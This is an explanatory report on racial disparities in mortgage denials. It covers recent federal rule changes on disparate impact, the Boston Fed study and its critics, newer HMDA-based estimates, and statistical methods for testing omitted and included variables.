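NCLC argues that the old interpretation was correct. A Senate committee report shows that Congress had *Griggs* in mind, and Congress later amended the Act several times without restricting disparate-impact claims. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an anti-discrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as to motives, and if that reading fits the law's purpose. The Court was interpreting the Fair Housing Act, so the two sides can still disagree about whether the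 credit statute's wording passes the same test.

The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil-rights group, has asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the Bureau's rule. It also objects that the Bureau allowed only 32 days for comments and did not respond adequately to the more than 60,000 it received. The group did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds.

The rule still prohibits disparate treatment. It also prohibits lenders from using neutral criteria as stand-ins for a protected trait, intending to favour or harm a group, as the law firm Cooley explains in its note for lenders, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

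The same rule weakens action against redlining, which means denying credit to a neighbourhood because of its residents' race. HMDA data can show that a lender receives few applications from Black neighbourhoods where its competitors receive many. Regulators could previously treat a lender's choices about branches and advertising as unlawful discouragement of applicants. Cooley notes that these choices alone no longer count, because the ban on discouragement now covers only statements, including images.

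The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages. The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but it can't overturn the Supreme Court's decision that the Act allows these claims. Private plaintiffs may have to bring most of them, since federal supervisors are doing less. The OCC has removed disparate impact from its guidance and deferred its upcoming fair-lending examinations.

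Some states are moving the other way. Illinois passed a law in July that prohibits lenders from using criteria with a discriminatory effect unless the criteria are necessary for a substantial, legitimate interest that no other practice could serve. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Orrick's *Illinois expands state disparate-impact liability to lending and credit decisions* (2026).

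A new California law requires the state to look for discrimination in mortgage lending. *California fair lending, condo bills force lenders to adjust* (McNamara, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Fair Lending Examination Act, which became law on September 30. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 801* (2026), the state must examine the mortgage lending of the banks, credit unions and mortgage companies it supervises, generally at least once every four years. Examiners must check compliance with both federal and state law. If they find a discriminatory effect that the lender's legitimate business interests don't explain, the state must take steps to have it corrected.

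In a statement from the Greenlining Institute, an advocacy group that supported the bill, its author, Mia Bonta, described it as a way to fill the gap left by the federal government. It can fill only part of that gap, because national banks such as Wells Fargo answer to the OCC and California's examiners won't visit them. The findings will also be confidential, so community groups won't learn which lenders failed.

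### Screening for intentional discrimination

The end of disparate-impact liability under the credit statute has a limited effect on the standard examination, because the FDIC manual never called for examiners to plan their work around disparate impact. When examiners rank denied applicants and look for overlaps, they are searching for unequal treatment of similar people, which remains illegal.

The change matters when examiners trace a gap to a neutral rule. The manual's example is a lender that makes no home loans below $60,000, which excludes a disproportionate number of minority applicants. Examiners would once have considered whether the lender had a business need for the minimum and whether a less harmful rule would work as well. Under the Bureau's rule, they can stop once they are satisfied that the lender applies the minimum to everyone and did not adopt it to exclude minority borrowers.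 A plaintiff could still challenge the minimum under the Fair Housing Act, and a California examiner could object to it.

A regulator that pursues only intentional discrimination should therefore screen for gaps among applicants with similar finances rather than raw gaps. It should do this particularly where staff have discretion, such as when they can override the underwriting software, grant exceptions or set prices.

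The case also depends on what the regulator accepts as proof. Under the manual, an unexplained difference in the treatment of similar applicants can be enough, without any evidence of prejudice or a conscious plan. The CFPB now looks for direct evidence of intent. The manual's example of such evidence is a loan officer who tells a customer that the lender doesn't like making home loans to Native Americans. Few lenders are likely to say this openly. GAO observed that victims often don't know they have been discriminated against, and that some patterns show up only in complex statistical analysis. An agency that wants direct evidence can still use a screen to decide whose emails and policies to read. But if it stops comparing files, it will miss lenders that treat similar people differently and leave no written record of the reason.

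## How much of the gap remains when more is known about applicants?

Examiners with a lender's files can see most of what the lender knew about an applicant, but analysts who work from reported data can't. Economists call the resulting error in the analysts' estimate of the remaining gap *omitted-variable bias*. A short formula gives the size of this error and helps in judging any claim that missing data explain a gap.

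### How a missing factor creates a gap

Suppose lenders consider an applicant's cash reserves, the savings left over after the purchase, but don't report them. A simple version of the lender's decision is:

D = a + b·r + c·X + g·w

Here r is 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for a white one, X stands for the recorded factors, and w is 1 if the applicant has low reserves. The analyst wants to know b, the difference that race makes to the chance of denial when everything else is equal. Without w, the analyst can only compare applicants with the same X, and that comparison gives:

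measured gap = b + g × d

The error is g × d, where g is the effect of low reserves on the chance of denial, and d is the difference between the groups in the share with low reserves, among applicants who are alike on the recorded factors.

Suppose a lender ignores race, so b is zero. It denies 24% of applicants with low reserves and 4% of the rest, a difference of 20 points. Among applicants with equal credit scores, 35% of Black applicants and 25% of white applicants have low reserves.

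| Applicants with equal scores | Denials, low reserves | Denials, adequate reserves | All denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 white | 60 of 250 | 30 of 750 | 90 (9%) |
| 1,000 Black | 84 of 350 | 26 of 650 | 110 (11%) |

The analyst measures a gap of 2 points (20 points × 10%) at a lender that applies one rule to everybody.

There is no error if either g or d is zero. The error can also hide a gap, if the group that lenders treat worse is stronger on the missing factor. A new field can reduce the error from factors that are still missing. For example, people with low credit scores often have low savings too, so comparing applicants with equal scores makes d smaller for savings.

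At these denial rates, cash reserves alone could explain an 8-point gap only if the share with low reserves differed by 40 points between Black and white applicants with the same recorded finances. But several unrecorded factors could together explain a gap that size.

### The Boston study

The first HMDA data to include denials by race covered 1990 and showed that lenders turned down Black and Hispanic applicants two to three times as often as white applicants. Lenders replied that the data left out credit histories, debts and the size of the loan relative to the home's value (Boston Fed, 2020). They were claiming, in effect, that differences in these factors explained the whole gap.

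Economists at the Boston Fed tested the claim by collecting the missing facts. For *Mortgage Lending in Boston*, Munnell, Browne and colleagues (1992) asked 131 lenders for 38 more pieces of information on every Black and Hispanic applicant and on a random sample of 3,300 white applicants. The list, drawn from conversations with lenders and underwriters, included late payments, bankruptcies, total debts, savings, employment, and whether a mortgage insurer had turned the applicant down. The lenders that tracked their costs reported about an hour's work and $30 per application.

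In the final sample, lenders denied 10.3% of the 2,340 applications from white applicants and 28.1% of the 722 from Black and Hispanic applicants. The researchers combined the two minority groups because there were too few Hispanic applicants to analyse separately.

The new facts helped the researchers predict denials much more accurately. Using only race, sex, income and loan amount, which HMDA already recorded, they predicted denial rates of 14% for applicants with light debts and 16% for those with heavy debts. The actual rates were 10% and 39%. With the new facts, they predicted 11% and 32%.

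A large gap remained. The researchers estimated that lenders would have denied 17% of minority applicants with the same finances, jobs and properties as the white applicants, whose denial rate was 11%. The *American Economic Review* published a revised version of the study in 1996. The Wilson Quarterly's *Race and Real Estate* gives the revised study's adjusted denial rates as 28% for minority applicants and 20% for white applicants. Later researchers use this 8-point gap as their benchmark.

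The researchers changed their equation between the two versions, and they seem to have changed the starting point too. The 28% matches the actual minority denial rate, so the 1996 comparison appears to be about white applicants with minority applicants' finances. Both versions use logistic regression, in which race typically adds more percentage points to a doubtful applicant's chance of denial than to a safe applicant's.

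Large differences in wealth did not matter much. Among approved applicants, median net wealth was $93,000 for white borrowers and $39,000 for Black and Hispanic borrowers, so d in the formula was large. But g was close to zero. Wealth had no statistically significant effect on denials, and loan officers had told the researchers that they gave it little attention.

Lenders approved 97% of minority applicants with unblemished records. But over 80% of all applicants had some blemish, and Munnell and colleagues concluded that lenders overlooked blemishes more readily in white applicants. Bostic (1996), in *The Role of Race in Mortgage Lending*, re-examined the data and likewise found significant racial differences only among marginal applicants. This supports the examiners' practice of concentrating on borderline files. However, Munnell and colleagues also found that denied minority applicants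 had weaker finances, on average, than denied white applicants. Almost every denial would therefore look reasonable by itself, and the pattern appeared only across many applications.

### The dispute over Boston

Critics suggested that other factors were also missing. American Banker's *Boston Fed's Bias Study Was Deeply Flawed* reported that adding several variables reduced minority applicants' excess risk of denial from 60% to 23%. These variables included whether the applicant's credit history met the lender's guidelines and whether the lender had been unable to verify some information.

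Browne and Tootell, who co-wrote the study, replied in 1995 that lenders' answers to the guidelines question were not facts about the applicant. Lenders filled in the survey after making their decisions, and they recorded some rejected applicants as failing the credit guidelines even though those applicants had almost no credit problems. The answers also depended on the applicant's debts and down payment, which are not part of a credit history. In Browne and Tootell's baseline, being Black or Hispanic raised the odds of denial (denials divided by approvals) by 86%. Adding the question about unverified information reduced that increase to 77%, and adding the guidelines question instead reduced it to 60%.

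Their objection is strong. If lenders judged white applicants' credit histories more generously, controlling for that judgement would remove some of the discrimination from the estimate. But lenders could also have had sound reasons for their judgements that the other variables didn't capture, and the survey data can't distinguish those reasons from discrimination.

The economist Mark Zandi suggested that falling house prices had made loans to minority applicants riskier. In *Critique of Boston Lending Study Missed the Mark*, an exchange with Browne, he notes that cheaper homes lost nearly 20% of their value in 1990 in Suffolk County, where 60% of the Black and Hispanic applicants lived, while expensive homes lost little. Minority applicants were plausibly more exposed to falling prices, but an effect on denials is harder to find. The Boston researchers had added local house-price changes,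 vacancy rates and foreclosure rates to their analysis, and the estimated effect of race hardly changed.

Other critics blamed errors in the data. One loan was recorded as 946% of the home's value. Stan Liebowitz and Ted Day said the effect of race disappeared when they excluded inconsistent and extreme records. American Banker's *Fannie Mae Review of Boston Fed Study Confirms Loan Bias* reported that Fannie Mae's re-analysis also found many inaccurate or unusual records, but that the effect persisted in the clean data. Browne and Tootell dropped 184 applications with extreme values and got the same estimate as before. They argued that the effect disappears only when critics discard many of the minority applications, of which lenders had denied only about 200.

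The small sample also limits comparisons between property types. The estimated effect of race was large for single-family homes but close to zero for the 393 applications to buy buildings with two to four homes. Browne and Tootell found no statistical basis for treating the property types separately, but with so few applications they could easily have missed a real difference.

Critics also argued that if lenders had held minority applicants to a higher standard, the minority applicants they approved should have defaulted less often. Browne and Tootell answered that average default rates depend on the whole mix of approved borrowers, so they can't show whether lenders applied a higher standard.

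Ross and Yinger (2002), in *Looking the Other Way*, concluded that most of these criticisms failed. They took more seriously the possibility that lenders may have different standards for legitimate reasons, and that minority applicants may choose lenders that suit them less well. They tested this by adding characteristics of each lender's loans to the Boston data. Standards did vary between lenders, but allowing for this didn't change the estimated gap, and they considered the remaining gap a sign of discrimination. The evidence for that is good but covers one city in 1990, and no one had repeated the study when Ross and Yinger wrote.

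### What the newer fields changed

Analysts who lacked applicants' credit scores continued to find large gaps. Using public records, Garcia and Garriga found a gap of 7.8 points. Bhutta and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Robert Bartlett and three co-authors that found gaps of 7 to 10 points, and a 2023 study by Marco Giacoletti and two co-authors that found a gap of 7 points.

Bhutta and colleagues added the missing fields in steps to the same roughly 9.5 million applications from 2018 and 2019 to see how much of the gap came from leaving them out. The table gives each group's denial rate minus the white rate, in percentage points.

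| Factors held equal | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Fields available before 2018, such as income and loan amount | 8.4 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Also credit score | 5.0 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Also debt-to-income and loan-to-value ratios | 3.2 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Also the lender | 2.7 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

With only the older fields, the gap between Black and white applicants is 8.4 points, within the range that Bartlett's team found. Adding the credit score and the two ratios removes more than 5 of those points. The credit score alone accounts for 3.4 of them, although its share would have been different if the researchers had added the ratios first.

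Giacoletti's team recognised that differences in credit could explain part of its 7-point gap. It used the timing of decisions within each month to estimate that at least half of the gap was disparate treatment. That would be 3.5 points or more, which is larger than the whole residual gap in the confidential data. Both results can be right only if the two teams' loans differed in some important way, or if the recorded credit factors reflect some of the unequal treatment.

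For Asian applicants, missing data hides much of the gap in denial rates. Their raw gap with white applicants is only 1.2 points, but it grows to 3.5 when they are compared with white applicants who have similar incomes and loans. In Bhutta and colleagues' main sample, Asian applicants had higher incomes and credit scores than white applicants and borrowed less relative to the home's value, so one would expect lenders to deny them less often. Regulators who screened by raw denial rates would give these applicants little attention.

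### Two studies of the same records

Bhutta and colleagues' main estimate, the fall from 9 points to 2, covers only applications that lenders had run through one of the three main underwriting systems. Comparing Black and white applicants with the same software recommendation reduced the gap to 4.3 points, and the other recorded factors account for the rest of the fall. The final gaps were 0.9 points for Hispanic applicants and 1.4 for Asian applicants.

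Lenders were more likely to deny a Black applicant than a similar white one whether or not the software had recommended approval. The residual gap was 1.8 points when it had and 3.0 points when it had not. The gap also varied between lenders. For each of the three minority groups, at least 85 of the 100 largest lenders had a gap above zero, and at least ten had one of 4 points or more.

Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024), two economists at the OCC, analysed the same two years of confidential data in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*. They focused on 30-year home-purchase loans without government insurance. They first held only the credit score and the two ratios equal, and then the lender as well.

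| | Bhutta and colleagues | Lewis-Faupel and Tenev |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Nearly 9 million, for purchase or refinancing | 4.1 million, for purchase |
| White denial rate | 8% | 5.3% |
| Raw Black–white gap | 9.1 points | 8.4 points |
| Gap after first controls | 4.3 (software's recommendation) | 3.2 (credit score and ratios) |
| Final gap | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Final gap as a share of the raw gap | 22% | 32% |
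| Final gap as a share of the white denial rate | 25% | 51% |

Lewis-Faupel and Tenev also found a raw gap of 10.2 points and a final gap of 3.6 points in a broader sample of 11 million applications.

Both teams found very small remaining gaps in interest rates. In the OCC study, Black borrowers paid 0.18 percentage points more than white borrowers before any controls and 0.01 points more after all of them. Hispanic borrowers paid 0.21 points more before controls. Holding credit equal reduced this gap to about 0.10, and comparing borrowers at the same lender reduced it to 0.02, which means that much of their extra cost came from borrowing at more expensive lenders. Bhutta and colleagues also found remaining gaps of 0.01 and 0.02 points, which add a dollar or two to the monthly payment on a $250,000 loan.

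Other researchers have found similar gaps in denials. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev cite a study by Kim-Eng Ky and Katherine Lim covering 2018 to 2020, with estimates often within a point of their own, and one by Stephen Popick on the 2020 data. In the published abstract of their study (*Journal of Finance*, 2025), Bhutta and colleagues still put the residual gap at 1 to 2 points. These estimates predate the rise in denials for insufficient income that the CFPB found in 2022, so the gap may have changed since.

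### Why the two teams drew different conclusions

Bhutta and colleagues conclude that disparate treatment plays a limited role in denials, while Lewis-Faupel and Tenev emphasise that large barriers remain. Their final gaps differ by less than a percentage point, and much of the contrast comes from what each team compares its gap with. Bhutta and colleagues compare their 2-point gap with the raw gap of 9 points and the 8 points in Boston, and find that recorded factors explain most of the difference. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev compare their 2.7-point gap with a white denial rate of 5.3%, and find that Black applicants are about 50% more likely to be denied than white applicants with the same credit score and ratios at the same lender.

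Both comparisons are valid. The first is more useful for deciding whether to concentrate on lenders' conduct or applicants' finances, and the second for judging what the remaining gap means to applicants. In Bhutta and colleagues' sample, 2 percentage points is about 13,500 of the 676,000 applications from Black applicants.

The teams also chose their controls for different purposes. Bhutta and colleagues wanted to isolate disparate treatment, so they controlled for as many legitimate influences as they could. They say their 2-point gap probably still overstates it, because further tests suggest that unrecorded risk explains some of the gap. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev wanted an upper limit on the effect of discrimination across the market. They left out factors that only some lenders use, such as location, because controlling for them could absorb part of a racial gap. Their figure is an upper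 limit only if the missing factors, on balance, count against Black applicants and the recorded ones don't reflect unequal treatment.

Lewis-Faupel and Tenev set out to measure barriers to getting a loan rather than to detect discrimination, so they count anything that stops people from getting one, even if every lender is fair. Their estimate of the gap fell from 3.2 to 2.7 points when they compared applicants at the same lender, which may mean that Black applicants tend to use stricter lenders. A study of disparate treatment would exclude that 0.5-point difference, but it matters to a study of who can get a mortgage.

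Denials over paperwork are harder to interpret. Bhutta and colleagues found that lenders attributed a substantial share of the excess denials to incomplete applications and unverified information. A lender can legitimately refuse an applicant who never sends a payslip. But in a survey of people who did get mortgages, Black borrowers were almost 10 percentage points more likely than similar white borrowers to say that processing delays had forced them to redo paperwork. If lenders give Black applicants less help, some of the denials for missing documents result from unequal treatment. Bhutta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

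The conclusions support different policies. Bhutta and colleagues expect little further gain from stricter enforcement and suggest improving applicants' credit, or the way lenders measure it. They also warn that their result reflects decades of scrutiny, and that discrimination could become more common if enforcement were relaxed. They attribute the fall in the gap from 8 points in Boston to 2 nationally mainly to lenders complying better with the law. That is plausible, but it compares one city's home-purchase loans with a much wider set of loans across the country.

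The raw figures would not have shown any such progress. Ross and Yinger noted that lenders denied Black applicants about twice as often as white applicants in every year from 1995 to 2000, and took the lack of change as a reason to think discrimination had persisted. In Bhutta and colleagues' data for 2018 and 2019, lenders still denied Black applicants more than twice as often.

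## How can an analyst test for factors the data do not record?

Both teams acknowledge that lenders knew things about applicants that the reports leave out, such as their cash reserves. An analyst without those facts can still calculate how strong their influence would have to be to produce the gap, as Lewis-Faupel and Tenev did. Bhutta and colleagues instead examined the recommendations of software that received more of the facts but not the applicant's race.

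### How strong would the missing factor have to be?

The formula g × d works well for a yes-or-no factor such as low reserves. It is awkward for something like job stability, which has no natural unit, and for several factors acting together. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, get round this by measuring each relationship as a share of variation explained. The analyst first lets the recorded factors explain as much as they can. Of the variation left over, the missing factor explains a share p of the variation in denials and a share q of the variation in race, meaning which applicants are Black. Then:

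error ÷ measured gap = √(p × q/(1 − q)) ÷ f

Here f measures how well race itself predicts denial. It comes from f² = R²/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the leftover variation in denials that race explains. If the right-hand side equals 1, the missing factor can account for the whole gap.

Many combinations of p and q give that result, so Cinelli and Hazlett summarise them with the case in which p and q are equal. They call this common value the robustness value, or RV. Putting RV in place of both p and q gives RV²/(1 − RV) = f², and solving for RV gives:

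RV = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

A factor is strong enough to erase the gap if it explains at least this share of the leftover variation in both denials and race, but not if it explains less than this share of each.

Lewis-Faupel and Tenev applied the formula to the 3.2-point gap between Black and white applicants with similar credit scores and ratios, which they measured before comparing applicants at the same lender. Race explained 0.09% of the leftover variation in denials, so R² is 0.0009 and f² is about the same. The formula gives ½(0.0600 − 0.0009), or 2.96%. The published figure is 2.90% because they used an unrounded R².

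The R² is tiny because lenders approve most applicants of every race, so an applicant's race does little to predict whether they are denied. A larger sample wouldn't make the result more robust. Cinelli and Hazlett illustrate their method with a survey of roughly 800 people from Darfur, which tested whether being injured in an attack changed attitudes to peace. That estimate was only about four standard errors from zero, but its robustness value was 13.9%. The mortgage gap is dozens of standard errors from zero, which rules out chance, but a missing factor could erase it while being much weaker than one that could erase the Darfur estimate.

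### Credit score as a yardstick

Cinelli and Hazlett suggest comparing the missing factor with a recorded one that the analyst knows to be important, rather than applying a universal threshold to the robustness value. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev used the credit score for this comparison and asked whether a missing factor one, two or three times as strong could fully explain each gap in denials.

| Group compared with white applicants | Gap in points | Robustness value | As strong as credit score | Twice as strong | Three times as strong |
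|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.2 | 2.90% | Gap survives | Could erase it | Could erase it |
| Hispanic | 2.0 | 2.29% | Gap survives | Could erase it | Could erase it |
| Asian | 2.7 | 2.93% | Gap survives | Gap survives | Gap survives |

A missing factor may greatly shrink a gap even if it cannot eliminate it. For Hispanic applicants, the researchers report that the credit score explains 4.52% of the leftover variation in denials and 0.74% of the leftover variation in ethnicity. Under the first formula, an equally strong missing factor could remove about 79% of the gap, leaving 0.4 of the 2.0 points. A factor about a quarter stronger than the credit score could remove all of it.

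The calculation applies to all the missing factors together, including reserves, job history, the property appraisal and the quality of the paperwork. Combined, they could plausibly matter as much to lenders as the credit score, although it is hard to think of a single one that matters more.

Unrecorded factors can change the result only through the part of their influence that the recorded factors don't already capture. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) warns that earlier sensitivity analyses can give wrong answers when the recorded factors correlate with the missing ones. Cinelli and Hazlett handle this by considering only the part of the missing factor that the recorded ones can't predict. This is mathematically sound, but a loan officer who knows how much savings matter may have little idea how much they matter after accounting for credit score.

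The result for Asian applicants looks the most robust because the credit score is a weak benchmark for them. Their robustness value is almost the same as that for Black applicants, so their gap must survive an unrecorded factor three times as strong as the credit score because the score does less to distinguish Asian applicants from the rest. Cinelli and Hazlett caution that comparison with a weak factor can make a finding look safer than it is. Difficulty with documents, which lenders often cite for the excess denials of Asian applicants, could separate the groups much more than credit scores do.

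An analyst can also use the method to test a finding of little discrimination. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020) used the same kind of analysis on prosecutors' charging decisions and found little effect of race. But if the researchers had missed a factor as strong as everything they recorded apart from the alleged offences, the true effect could have been more than 13%. They treated this as an extreme case and still concluded that race had a limited effect. A regulator should therefore do the calculation for lenders with small gaps as well as large ones. The formulas above are for linear regression, which both mortgage teams used. *Long Story Short* (2021) develops equivalents for more flexible machine-learning models.

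### A recommendation that cannot depend on race

Sensitivity analysis shows how strong the missing factors would need to be to explain a gap between groups, but not whether those factors differ between the groups. Underwriting software's recommendations give some evidence of whether they do. Fannie Mae's race-blind system uses several factors that HMDA reports omit, such as cash reserves, length of credit history and recent credit inquiries. If it recommends against Black applicants more often than against white applicants with the same recorded finances, the unrecorded factors must be responsible for the difference.

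Bhutta and colleagues ran the same regression on the software's recommendations as on the lenders' decisions, without using the recommendation as a control.

| Gap with white applicants, in points | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, before controls | 8.5 | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Software, after controls | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Lender, after controls including the recommendation | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

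Black applicants therefore tend to be weaker on the factors available only to the software and the lender. The software's gap and the lenders' gap are both widest at low credit scores.

Adding the software's recommendation to the other controls only reduced the lenders' gap for Black applicants from 2.4 points to 2.0. But the recommendation is a crude summary of the information the software uses. Suppose the software requires only two months' reserves and a lender requires six. An applicant with three months' reserves and one with eight get the same recommendation, but the lender turns down the first. If Black applicants are more likely to have reserves between those two levels, a gap will remain even among applicants with the same recommendation.

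This explanation is less convincing for Hispanic and Asian applicants. The software finds almost no unrecorded difference between them and white applicants, but lenders still deny them more often, and the comparison can't show why. Two differences might cancel out in the software. For example, a group might have larger reserves but shorter credit histories, and a lender that gave more weight to credit history than the software does would deny that group more often. The gap might also come from factors the software doesn't assess, such as whether the documents support the stated income, or from discrimination.

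A language model could serve as another decision-maker that doesn't know the applicant's race. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on real loan applications and found that their recommendations correlated strongly with lenders' decisions when race was withheld. When the researchers signalled race, the models recommended more denials for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. An analyst would therefore have to remove names and locations, which can also signal race, as well as the race field. But a model given only the reported fields can't reveal anything about unreported ones. Fannie Mae's software is useful for this purpose because it has information the analyst lacks.

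### The lender-strictness test

Bhutta and colleagues then looked for signs that lenders' own standards on unrecorded factors produce the remaining gap. They studied the 100 lenders that made the most loans in their data.

For each lender, they estimated how much more often it denied minority applicants than similar white applicants. They let the effects of credit score, debt and down payment differ between lenders so that, for example, one lender's tougher rule on credit scores wouldn't show up as a racial gap. They also estimated each lender's "strictness", which is how much more often it denied white applicants than the market average for white applicants with the same recorded finances. They measured strictness using only white applicants so that any mistreatment of minority applicants wouldn't affect it.

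Stricter lenders had larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.63 for Black applicants, 0.50 for Hispanic applicants and 0.65 for Asian applicants. The gap between Black and white applicants averaged 0.7 points among the most lenient third of lenders and 3.8 points among the strictest third. The researchers infer that minority applicants more often fall short of strict lenders' unrecorded standards, so they think the residual gap overstates disparate treatment.

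A lender that denies more people also has more opportunities to deny them unfairly. Suppose two strict lenders each have 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants with the same recorded finances. Both lenders deny 40 applicants from each group for ordinary reasons, and both have a rule about reserves that an underwriter can waive.

| Lender | Group | Fail the reserves rule | Denied under the rule | All denials |
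|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | White | 250 | 50 (20%) | 90 (9%) |
| Even-handed | Black | 350 | 70 (20%) | 110 (11%) |
| Biased | White | 250 | 50 (20%) | 90 (9%) |
| Biased | Black | 250 | 70 (28%) | 110 (11%) |

More Black applicants have low reserves at the even-handed lender, while the underwriter at the biased lender waives the rule less often for Black applicants. Both lenders have a 2-point gap in denial rates. A lenient lender without the rule would deny 4% of each group and have no gap. The correlation between strictness and the gap would therefore be the same whether strict lenders were typically even-handed or biased.

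If every lender denied Black applicants a fifth more often than similar white applicants, the gap in percentage points would be wider at stricter lenders, and this would account for most of the observed increase. The published averages fit this alternative fairly well. Lenders denied 8% of white applicants overall. The most lenient third denied similar white applicants about 3.5 points less often than average and the strictest third 9.6 points more often, which implies denial rates of roughly 4.5% and 17.6%. The gap for Black applicants is about 16% of the white denial rate at lenient lenders and 22% at strict ones.

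### Which checks can tell the explanations apart?

Several of the researchers' checks establish that strictness is a real feature of lenders, not just a result of strict lenders attracting weak applicants. White applicants to strict lenders had slightly better credit scores than those at lenient lenders (718 against 712) and larger down payments, and the software found no sign that they were riskier in unrecorded ways. The measure also held up when the researchers recalculated it for white applicants with lower incomes and credit scores, and lenders that were strict with white applicants were also strict with Black applicants. These checks don't test for bias, because the biased lender in the example would pass all of them.

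A related check compares the software's own racial gap at the two kinds of lender. It was 1.5 points at lenient lenders and 1.9 at strict ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. So Black applicants' unrecorded disadvantage was about the same at both, and something strict lenders do must widen their own racial gap. They could be applying a tough standard to everyone or applying a standard unevenly.

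Data on later repayment provide a little more evidence. Bhutta and colleagues matched 48 lenders to public records from Ginnie Mae, a government corporation that guarantees securities backed by federally insured mortgages. They measured how many of each lender's loans fell at least 60 days behind within a year. Stricter lenders had fewer late payers. This was also true among borrowers with similar credit scores, debts and down payments, though the relationship was weaker.

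Strict lenders therefore seem to use unrecorded information that predicts repayment. This is good evidence that g in the earlier formula is above zero. It doesn't show that the standards exclude more Black applicants. Nor does it show that lenders apply them equally, since a lender can have a sensible rule about reserves and waive it mainly for white applicants. The researchers couldn't break down repayment by both lender and race, so they couldn't use repayment data to test for bias.

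The correlations for Hispanic and Asian applicants count against the simplest form of the researchers' explanation. If weaker reserves or credit histories caused the pattern, it should be clearest for Black applicants, the only one of the three groups for which the software's recommendations show a sizeable unrecorded disadvantage. Yet the correlation is as high for Asian applicants. The explanation could still be right if strict lenders are particularly demanding about documents or other things the software doesn't assess, but then the software provides no evidence that these groups are weaker in those respects.

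### Looking for bias where it should be worst

Other checks compare places and lenders where an analyst would expect more or less prejudice. Fintech lenders automate more of the application process and have no in-person contact with borrowers, so they should have smaller gaps if loan officers' prejudice is the main cause. But Bhutta and colleagues found that, across all loans, the gap between Black and white applicants was 1.9 points larger at fintech lenders than elsewhere.

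But fintech lenders also deny more people, so the comparison has the same weakness as the strictness test. An analyst can roughly adjust for this using the figures for home-purchase loans. Conforming loans are those that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac can buy. FHA stands for the Federal Housing Administration.

| Loan and lender | Overall denial rate | Black–white gap in points | Gap as a share of denial rate |
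|---|---|---|---|
| Conforming: banks and credit unions | 4.9% | 1.5 | 31% |
| Conforming: other non-banks | 5.3% | 1.6 | 30% |
| Conforming: fintech | 9.0% | 2.3 | 26% |
| FHA: banks and credit unions | 9.8% | 2.4 | 24% |
| FHA: other non-banks | 10.1% | 2.3 | 23% |
| FHA: fintech | 15.3% | 3.4 | 22% |

Relative to their overall denial rates, fintech lenders have about the same gap as other lenders or a slightly smaller one. The difference is too small to mean much, given the uncertainty in the fintech estimates. This is still the most direct check for biased judgement, because prejudiced loan officers can't react to customers they never meet. It suggests that face-to-face prejudice isn't the main cause of the gap. It can't rule out bias by the underwriters who review fintech applications, or an online process that gives less help to people with complicated paperwork.

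The researchers also found no sign that gaps were larger in counties where a few lenders dominate and could more easily afford to turn away good customers. Lenders' gaps were larger in areas where people made more racially charged Google searches, by about 0.2 points for each standard deviation. But the software's gap was 0.3 points larger in those areas, and prejudice can't explain that because the software wasn't given applicants' race. Unrecorded differences between applicants could therefore plausibly explain the lenders' pattern as well. Without the software for comparison, an analyst might have taken that pattern as evidence of prejudice.

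These results support the researchers' view that unrecorded risk explains some of the gap for Black applicants, but they don't show how much, and the case is weaker for the other two groups. A regulator can still use strictness to choose which lenders to examine. A correlation of 0.63 means that strictness accounts for about 40% of the variation between lenders in the gap for Black applicants. A lender whose gap is large for its strictness deserves attention before one whose gap is typical of strict lenders. But a strict lender with a typical gap could be either of the two in the example. To tell which, an examiner would have to open the loan files and count how many applicants of each race failed the reserves rule.

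## Can the analysis hide discrimination instead of revealing it?

The even-handed lender's 2-point gap disappears once an examiner counts who failed the reserves rule, because the lender denied 20% of those applicants in each group. But if reserves had nothing to do with repayment, the lender would be turning away extra Black applicants for no good reason, and the analyst would have hidden the evidence by controlling for the rule. *Included-variable bias* is the error in a residual gap that results when an analyst controls for a factor that is unjustified or stands in for the protected trait.

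### The diploma at Duke Power

*Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971) is the clearest example of the problem. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion, an appeals court had allowed Duke Power's diploma and test requirements because it saw no discriminatory purpose behind them. The Supreme Court then struck the requirements down.

Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, in *Supporting Information for Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, turn the case into a simple model. Only workers with a diploma can win promotion, and their chance depends on their experience. A worker with more experience than 80% of colleagues has an 80% chance with a diploma and none without one. Black and white workers are equally experienced, so half of those with diplomas win promotion in each group. Suppose 70% of white workers and 30% of Black workers have diplomas:

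| Workers | Promoted, with diploma | Promoted, without diploma | All promotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 white | 350 of 700 (50%) | 0 of 300 | 350 (35%) |
| 1,000 Black | 150 of 300 (50%) | 0 of 700 | 150 (15%) |

An analyst who compares workers with the same experience finds a gap of 20 points, which disappears if the analyst also controls for the diploma. Both calculations are correct. The company did treat workers with the same experience and education alike, but the plaintiffs were complaining about the 20-point gap.

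The same thing happens with redlining. Suppose a lender denies 20% of applicants from the east side of a city and 5% of equally creditworthy applicants from elsewhere. If 70% of Black applicants and 20% of white applicants live on the east side, the lender denies 15.5% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants. Controlling for neighbourhood reduces this 7.5-point gap to zero.

That 7.5 points is 15 points × 50%, the same g × d calculation that gave the omitted-variable error for cash reserves. The analyst should remove this product if the factor is a sound reason for denial and leave it in if it isn't, but can't tell which is true from the data on applications and denials.

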